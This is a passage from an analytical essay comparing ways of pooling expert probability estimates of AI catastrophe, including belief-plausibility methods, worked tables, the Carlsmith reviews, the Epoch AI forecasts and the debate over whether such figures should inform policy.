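In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) divide possible disasters into those people have observed, those they have only imagined, and those nobody has imagined. They propose a method that aims to move disasters out of the last group before they happen. An agency, such as an insurer, a charity or a government body, writes a detailed story about one catastrophe. Underwriters, who assess risks for insurers, estimate its probability and the losses it would cause, taking account of real events as well. The agency combines their estimates into a new figure for the risk, publishes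 it with the story, and starts on another. Carpenter and colleagues want the writers and underwriters to work independently.

This approach follows a US government exercise in terrorism insurance. Officials asked insurers to estimate their losses from an imaginary car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium over Atlanta, and specified the street corner and wind direction. Such detail helps people notice consequences they would otherwise miss. It also counters what Carpenter and colleagues call the Lucretius problem, the tendency to assume that nothing worse than the worst past event can happen.

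However, the exercise asked about losses, and the probability of an AI catastrophe is at least as hard to estimate. The chance of a bomb on that corner is practically zero, so the underwriters would have to estimate the probability of a whole class of similar attacks. Analysts would then have to make sure the classes don't overlap before adding their probabilities. The method also can't show how much danger remains unimagined. If later rounds add little to the total, most of the risk may be on the list, or the writers may have run out of ideas.

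### Belief and plausibility

Filling in a catch-all means putting a number on something nobody knows. Lohn's alternative, published in May 2026, is to report the ignorance separately. For example, a six-sided die might have one visible side with a star, two visible blank sides and three hidden sides. Lohn calls the share of evidence for an outcome its belief, which for rolling a star is 1/6, or 17%. Plausibility is what remains after subtracting the share of evidence against the outcome, here 4/6, or 67%. Someone asked for a single probability might say 1/3, because one of the three visible sides has a star.

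For AI risk, an expert would divide their confidence into three parts that sum to one: catastrophe, no catastrophe and ignorance. The belief in catastrophe is the first part, and the plausibility of catastrophe is the first plus the third. Lohn converts the three parts into a single probability by dividing the first by the sum of the first two. This leaves out ignorance, so very different states of knowledge can produce the same probability.

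| Catastrophe | No catastrophe | Ignorance | Probability | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 75% | 0% | 25% | 25% |
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 99.6% | 25% | 99.7% |

The first expert thinks the evidence is complete and mostly reassuring, while the second has hardly any evidence. A regulator might respond to the first with safety rules and to the second by funding research, but both experts would give the same answer if surveyed only on probabilities.

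The three-model example fits this scheme if the analyst treats the 20% catch-all as ignorance. The belief in catastrophe is then 12.1% and its plausibility 32.1%, the same limits as before. Lohn's formula for a single probability gives 12.1 / 80, or 15.2%, which is equivalent to assigning the catch-all the average probability from the listed models.

Lohn also shows how to combine experts who have independent evidence. Suppose the two experts from Lohn's earlier example, at 15% and 20%, both assign the rest of their confidence to no catastrophe. Multiplying their answers gives the support for each combination:

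| First expert | Second expert | Product |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | Catastrophe | 0.15 × 0.20 = 3% |
| No catastrophe | No catastrophe | 0.85 × 0.80 = 68% |
| Catastrophe | No catastrophe | 0.15 × 0.80 = 12% |
| No catastrophe | Catastrophe | 0.85 × 0.20 = 17% |

The last two rows are contradictory, so their 29% of the total counts as conflict. Dempster's rule discards the conflict and scales up the rest. Dividing 3% by 0.71 gives 4.2% for both belief and plausibility, which is also the result of starting from 50% and multiplying by the experts' odds. Yager's rule treats the conflict as ignorance, so belief is 3% and plausibility is 32% (3% + 29%).

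How the experts divide the remaining 85% and 80% matters even more. If they assign all of it to ignorance, there is no conflict, and both rules give a belief of 32% and a plausibility of 100%. An analyst who has only the two probabilities can't tell which case applies. Lohn therefore wants policymakers to also ask experts how strong the evidence is for catastrophe and how strong it is against.

Lohn acknowledges that the rules can produce paradoxes, and refers to work by the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh. Zadeh's best-known objection is to Dempster's rule, and it can be adapted to AI. Suppose one expert gives 99% to loss of control and 1% to misuse, and another gives 99% to no catastrophe and 1% to misuse. Dempster's rule makes misuse certain because it is the only outcome both experts give any support, even though both think it very unlikely. If two experts contradict each other completely,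 the rule gives no result, because it requires dividing by zero.

Yager's rule handles the first case more sensibly. It gives misuse a belief of 0.01% and assigns the other 99.99% to ignorance. But its results can depend on the order in which the analyst combines the experts' estimates. Suppose a third expert joins the original two and, like the first, gives catastrophe 15% and no catastrophe 85%. If the analyst adds the third expert last, catastrophe has a belief of 4.8% and a plausibility of 17.6%. If the analyst first combines the two experts who agree, then adds the one who gives catastrophe 20%, belief is 5.6% and plausibility is 21.8%.

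Both rules also assume that the experts' evidence is independent. When it isn't, Lohn applies logarithmic pooling to all three parts. Lohn's two extra questions are useful whichever rule the analyst prefers, and a regulator can read the answers without combining them. But the answers may be no more accurate than ordinary probabilities, and Lohn notes that forecasters have had much less practice giving them.

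## The same inputs under every method, and what the results are good for

The table below applies the methods to the three-model example. Each row uses weights from a different source, and the weights are listed in the order step-by-step, many-safeguards, track-record.

| Source of the weights | Weights | Linear pool | Logarithmic pool | What the linear figure assumes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 33%, 33%, 33% | 15.2% | 5.3% | One model is right, and each is equally likely to be |
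| Judgment, favouring the track record | 20%, 10%, 70% | 5.4% | 1.3% | One model is right, probably the track-record model |
| Judgment, half to the outside view | 25%, 25%, 50% | 11.5% | 3.0% | The inside and outside views are equally credible |
| Bayes' rule, after the accident | 30%, 60%, 10% | 25.6% | 16.0% | One model is right, and all three gave the accident a sensible probability |
| Stacking on years without a catastrophe | 0%, 0%, 100% | 0.5% | 0.5% | Quiet years show which model to trust |
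| Equal weights with a 20% catch-all | 27%, 27%, 27% | 12.1% to 32.1% | Almost anything | There is a 20% chance that all three models are wrong |

The logarithmic figures don't require any model to be right. The median, which ignores the weights, is 5%.

The rows aren't all estimates of the same situation. The 25.6% takes account of an accident that the other rows leave out, so it is higher partly because of that evidence. The stacking row is easy to dismiss, because a run of uneventful years always favours whichever model gives the lowest risk. Linear pooling with no catch-all and no accident gives 5.4% to 15.2%, and that whole range comes from different opinions about which model to trust.

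### The concerned and sceptical groups

Real estimates can be much further apart. Lohn illustrates the disagreement over AI risk with two groups that put the probability of an existential catastrophe at 25% and 0.1%. These were the groups' medians at the start of the adversarial collaboration. By the end, the medians were 20% and 0.12%.

| Weight on the concerned group | Linear, starting figures | Linear, final figures | Logarithmic, starting figures | Logarithmic, final figures |
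|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.6% | 2.1% | 0.18% | 0.20% |
| 50% | 12.6% | 10.1% | 1.8% | 1.7% |
| 90% | 22.5% | 18.0% | 15.7% | 12.8% |

Using the older figures changes each result by at most a quarter. Raising the concerned group's weight from 10% to 90% multiplies the linear pool by about 9 and the logarithmic pool by about 63. The choice of pooling rule matters most when that group has little weight. The linear pool is ten times the logarithmic one at a weight of 10%, but 1.4 times at 90%.

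The drop from 25% to 20% was partly a response to events outside the project. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* that six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and that three of them attributed the change to the attention policymakers and the public began paying to AI risk after GPT-4's release.

The study also used a strict definition of existential catastrophe. Humanity had to go extinct, or its population had to stay below one million, or its yearly output below $1 trillion, for at least a million years. A future in which AI systems permanently run the world while billions of people live comfortably would not count, though it might under Carlsmith's definition. The two groups' forecasts therefore don't belong in the same average as estimates based on Carlsmith's premises.

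### Twelve reviews of one argument

Carlsmith's reviewers come closer to estimating a single event. *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (Carlsmith, 2021) collects a dozen public reviews, along with each reviewer's overall probability of catastrophe by 2070. The estimates are 0.00002%, below 0.001%, 0.4%, 0.5%, 2%, 2%, 3.5%, 9%, 12%, 30%, 65% and above 77%. The calculations below treat the two limits as exact figures, weight every reviewer equally and leave out Carlsmith's own 5%.

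| Reviewers included | Median | Linear pool | Logarithmic pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| All twelve | 2.75% | 16.8% | 1.3% |
| Without the lowest | 3.5% | 18.3% | 3.4% |
| Without the highest | 2% | 11.3% | 0.77% |
| Without the two lowest | 6.25% | 20.1% | 7.4% |
| Without the two highest | 2% | 5.9% | 0.45% |

The lowest estimate, one in five million, comes from the philosopher David Thorstad. It is so low mainly because he gave the premise that alignment is difficult a probability of 0.1% and the premise about permanent disempowerment 0.5%. Leaving Thorstad out nearly triples the logarithmic pool but raises the linear pool by less than a tenth. The linear pool depends more on the highest estimates. The top two, from Nate Soares and Daniel Kokotajlo, account for 11.8 of its 16.8 percentage points.

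The logarithmic pool is sensitive to the second-lowest estimate. An anonymous computer scientist wrote only that the risk was below 0.001%. If they meant one in ten million, the logarithmic pool falls from 1.3% to 0.87%, while the other two averages stay the same. According to Carlsmith's table, this reviewer may have misread the final premise. Without that review, the logarithmic pool would be 2.4%.

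There is some doubt about the other inputs too. Kokotajlo's answers to the six premises multiply to about 44%, well below his overall estimate of 65%. An overall estimate can include scenarios the premises leave out, which may be a reason to prefer it, but then the reviewers aren't all estimating quite the same thing. Eli Lifland gave 30% for the catastrophe in Carlsmith's report and 35% to 40% for any existential catastrophe involving AI.

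All twelve were judging one argument, which would normally favour averaging log odds. But two tiny estimates, one of them possibly based on a misreading, pull that average down by a factor of almost six. The median seems the safest of the three summaries because it changes least, though it doesn't show that some reviewers think catastrophe is likely. Even the median depends on whose answers are included, since the reviewers' median in the Analytica model was 9.15%.

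The list could also have been much longer, because Open Philanthropy later paid for 21 superforecasters to review the same report. If an analyst added each of them to the list and weighted every entry equally, superforecasters would hold 64% of the total weight, and the result would mostly reflect the decision to recruit 21 of them rather than five.

### A review that used both rules

In early 2023, the research group Epoch AI published a review of forecasts of when AGI or transformative AI would arrive. The forecasts are out of date, but the review is a rare case of analysts publishing their weights and explaining their choice of rule for combining the forecasts.

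Epoch AI separated explicit models from overall judgments. For the models, eight staff members estimated how likely each one's assumptions were to be essentially accurate, and Epoch AI averaged their answers to get the weights. It pooled the models linearly because each began from different assumptions. For judgments by individuals and groups of forecasters, the staff estimated how well calibrated each source was. Epoch AI then took the geometric mean of odds, reasoning that these forecasters had already considered everything they knew. The dispute over Bates's essay also supports using linear pooling for models and the geometric mean of odds for overall judgments.

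| Model | Weight | Probability by 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Biological anchors (computing power compared with brains and evolution) | 50% | 47% |
| Davidson's semi-informative priors | 28% | 11% |
| Past transitions in economic growth | 16% | 8% |
| Rate of past insights in AI | 3% | 8% |
| Whole brain emulation (copying a human brain in software) | 3% | 25% |
| **Linear pool** | | **27%** |

The judgments gave 57% by 2050. Epoch AI didn't combine the two figures. A reader of Epoch's EA Forum summary asked how much weight each type of forecast should get, since their median dates were 44 years apart (2089 and 2045).

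In the published numbers, the probability by 2050 appears more sensitive to the weights than to the method of combining. Epoch AI wrote that its results were sensitive to both, but more so to the method. Applying the two rules directly to the models in the table gives 29% for linear pooling and 24% for logarithmic pooling. (Epoch AI got 27% because it first fitted a curve to each forecast.) Using each staff member's own weights instead of the average gives linear results from 16% to 41%. For the judgments, both rules give 57%. Epoch AI's statement may be truer of median dates, because the models' medians run from 2052 to beyond 3000.

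Another reader wished it were easier to tell how independent the forecasts were, since the forecasters on Metaculus had presumably read the other work. The review itself contains a clear overlap, because Ajeya Cotra wrote the biological anchors report, and Cotra's personal forecast, which uses an updated version of the same model, has 17% of the weight among the judgments. Keeping models and judgments apart prevents an analyst from counting the same reasoning twice in one average, but averaging the two results brings the problem back.

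A third reader objected to the linear average because whole brain emulation is a separate route to transformative AI, and the other models mostly describe different routes. With a weight of 3%, the emulation model hardly affects the average. But if it were an independent route with a 25% chance of success by 2050, adding it would raise the 29% from the other four models to 47%. That is probably too high because, as someone pointed out in reply, several of the other models implicitly allow for brain emulation already. The analyst has to read the models to judge how much they overlap, because the overlap can't be worked out from the weights or the pooling rule.

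### Which choice matters most

For each case, the next table divides the highest estimate by the lowest when an analyst changes one choice and keeps the others fixed.

| Case | Which estimates to admit | Weights | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three fictional models | 8.2 | 2.8 | 2.9 |
| Concerned and sceptical groups | 167 | 8.5 | 5.9 |
| Twelve reviewers | 3.4 | not varied | 13 |
| Epoch AI's review | 2.1 | 2.6 | 1.2 |

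The first column compares leaving out the highest fictional model with leaving out the lowest, and using only one group with using only the other. It also compares leaving out the two highest reviewers with leaving out the two lowest, and using only Epoch AI's models with using only its judgments. The second column compares equal weights with weights that favour the track record, a 10% weight on the concerned group with a 90% weight, and the most different sets of weights among Epoch AI's staff. Both columns use linear pooling, except for Epoch AI's figure for judgments. The last column compares the two pooling rules at equal weights, or at Epoch AI's average weights.

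The choice of which estimates to include usually affects the result most, followed by the weights and then the rule for combining them. This is partly arithmetic, since leaving a model out is the same as giving it a weight of zero, and no average can fall outside the range of the remaining estimates. The size of each effect also depends on how large a change one considers. Raising the weight on the concerned group from 45% to 55% would hardly change the result.

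The pooling rule matters so much for the reviewers because some of their estimates are thousands of times smaller than others. Which reviewers are included also matters more under logarithmic pooling, where leaving out two reviewers at one end of the range or the other changes the estimate by a factor of 17.

Readers are least able to check the choice of which models to include. They can object to published weights, but they have no record of a model that the analyst never considered.

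### Several models and one ranking

Jackson and colleagues report an emerging consensus among the 22 experts at the 2026 workshop in favour of working with several models rather than looking for the best one. Their first reason is that different questions need different models. A model designed to show whether an AI system has crossed a risk threshold may be poor at showing which safety measure would help most. Their second is that where nobody knows the right structure, comparing models built on different assumptions shows which assumptions most affect the answer.

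They also suggest that agreement on what to do may matter more than agreement on the size of the risk. Two models could give very different totals and still rank three safety measures in the same order. The mathematics of pooling supports this. If one measure leaves a lower risk than another under every model, it also leaves a lower pooled risk, whatever weights and whichever of the two rules the analyst uses. A regulator could then choose between the measures without settling any of the disputes about how to combine the models.

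Those disputes return when the models rank the measures differently. Suppose a regulator can pay for better monitoring of AI systems or better training methods, but not both.

| | Risk now | With monitoring | With training methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step model | 5% | 4.8% | 2% |
| Many-safeguards model | 40% | 30% | 39% |
| Track-record model | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Linear pool | 15.2% | 11.8% | 13.8% |
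| Logarithmic pool | 5.3% | 4.6% | 3.9% |

Linear pooling favours monitoring because it averages absolute changes in risk, and monitoring lowers the risk in the many-safeguards model by ten percentage points. Logarithmic pooling favours the training methods because it responds to proportional changes, and the training methods cut the risk in the step-by-step model by more than half. Even if every pooling method ranked the measures in the same order, the ranking wouldn't show how much is worth spending on each measure, because that depends on how much the measure reduces the risk.

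Jackson and colleagues think regulators may need conservative assumptions and upper-bound estimates to set thresholds. A weighted average is not an upper bound, because some of the models in it will normally give a higher risk. The conservative figure would be 40% in the three-model example and at least 77% for Carlsmith's reviewers. Using the highest credible estimate removes the argument about weights, but the result then depends on who decides which estimates are credible. An interested party could raise the bound by submitting one alarming model, or lower it by getting one disqualified.

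The law may also cover a different event from the one estimated. According to Jackson and colleagues, California's Senate Bill 53 counts a risk as catastrophic if it could contribute to more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. A developer can't use an estimate of extinction risk, however well combined, to determine whether its system exceeds that limit.

### The comparison with weather forecasting

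Jackson and colleagues compare this approach to the use of Bayesian model averaging to combine models in climate science and the study of epidemics. They add that in weather forecasting, the method has produced well-calibrated probabilities and narrower ranges than the unadjusted set of models.

Those successes depend on repeated outcomes. A forecaster can collect several hundred days on which the combined forecast gave a 10% chance of rain and check whether it rained on about a tenth of them. If it rained on a fifth, they can change the weights and test the new ones within months. If the risk of AI catastrophe were a steady 1% a year, the average wait for one would be a century, and the models would be obsolete long before then. Even with new outcomes every week, influenza forecasters still haven't found weights that reliably beat the plain median.

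Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that AI risk models lack the usual check against past outcomes, and that waiting for such outcomes would defeat the models' purpose. As partial substitutes, they suggest varying each input to see which ones the result depends on, or checking whether the same inputs stay important when different experts supply the numbers. Researchers can also test single steps, for example by running a trial that measures how much an AI model helps novice hackers complete a task. Such a trial could improve the estimate of one probability in a step-by-step model, but it wouldn't show whether the world is more like that model or the many-safeguards one.

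The comparison supports running several models and publishing how far apart their results are. It doesn't support the weights, the accuracy of the average, or reading the spread as a margin of error. Weather forecasters have checked how spread relates to error, but nobody can do that for AI catastrophe. Jackson and colleagues write that confidence should rise when models with different assumptions agree, but models of AI risk share many assumptions.

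Participants also discussed an institution like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which compares independently developed models and issues a common assessment. They thought copying it would be risky because consensus bodies are open to political pressure, and the panel's reports have historically understated how fast the climate would change. AI companies and their governments would have similar reasons to prefer low estimates. Such pressure would probably affect the choice of models and weights, where it is hardest to see.

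### Whether the estimates should inform policy

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024, reposted 2026), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue against using these probabilities in government decisions. They say the forecasts are only guesses, because nothing in the past resembles losing control of a superintelligent AI and nobody has a reliable theory from which to estimate the risk. Astronomers, by contrast, can estimate the risk from large asteroids because they have seen thousands of small impacts and understand the physics that links size to frequency.

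They also think a good track record doesn't help much, because it can't show whether someone exaggerates tiny risks. They imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability and another who also knows it but never gives a forecast below 1%. If the two answer different questions, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0% to 100%, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the better forecaster gets the better log score. If both answer the same questions, most of the luck cancels out, but it would still take roughly 100,000 forecasts, far more than any tournament on AI will collect.

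They also see no reason why combining forecasts would help, since most forecasters may share the same biases. They suspect that the forecasts are biased upwards, because people who believe AI will change the world are more likely to work on it. That is plausible for AI researchers, but superforecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress. And if the estimates are as unreliable as the essay argues, nobody can be confident that they are too high.

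Marco Grossi's *What are the odds?* makes a related but milder criticism, that any estimate of AI doom suffers from option uncertainty (not knowing what a given choice would lead to) and state-space uncertainty (not knowing all the ways the world could turn out). The second is the problem of the open list. Grossi wants people to include both in a qualitative discussion of the risk, which they can do while also calculating a number.

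Defenders of the estimates reply that governments can't avoid the judgment. Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, objects to the essay's view that forecasts of rare or distant events should inform policy only when they concern purely physical systems. That standard would also exclude forecasts of nuclear war, which governments have to plan for anyway. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares warnings about AI with engineers' warnings before the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. The engineers had no large statistical trials to rely on, but NASA still had to decide whether to launch. The paper argues that when doing nothing is one of the options, decision-makers have to work with rough and disputed probabilities.

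To make this reply more concrete, suppose a regulator will restrict AI development if the risk of existential catastrophe exceeds a certain level. The table uses the final medians from the adversarial collaboration to show how much weight the concerned group needs for the pooled risk to reach that level.

| Level at which the regulator acts | Weight needed, linear pooling | Weight needed, logarithmic pooling |
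|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | None | None |
| 1% | 4.4% | 40% |
| 10% | 50% | 85% |
| 25% | No weight is enough | No weight is enough |

A regulator whose threshold for acting is a 1% probability, and who decides not to act, is behaving as if the concerned group deserved less than 4.4% of the weight, or less than 40% under logarithmic pooling. This is true even if the regulator refuses to calculate a probability, but the judgment is then harder for others to examine.

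In the first and last rows, the regulator doesn't need to combine anything, because both groups are on the same side of the line. One sceptic in the study thought this was the actual situation, and that a 1% chance that 60% of humanity dies should lead to the same policy as a 25% chance, because both are far too high. It therefore makes sense to check whether any plausible weights would change the decision before arguing about which weights to use.

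The reply doesn't address another of Narayanan and Kapoor's arguments, that a government owes an explanation to the people a policy burdens, such as companies that would lose the right to release open AI models. Telling them that the pooled risk is 10.1% explains little when another rule would give 1.7%. The government would do better to explain why it takes the concerned group's arguments seriously enough to act, and what evidence would change its mind. The companies could then dispute those reasons.
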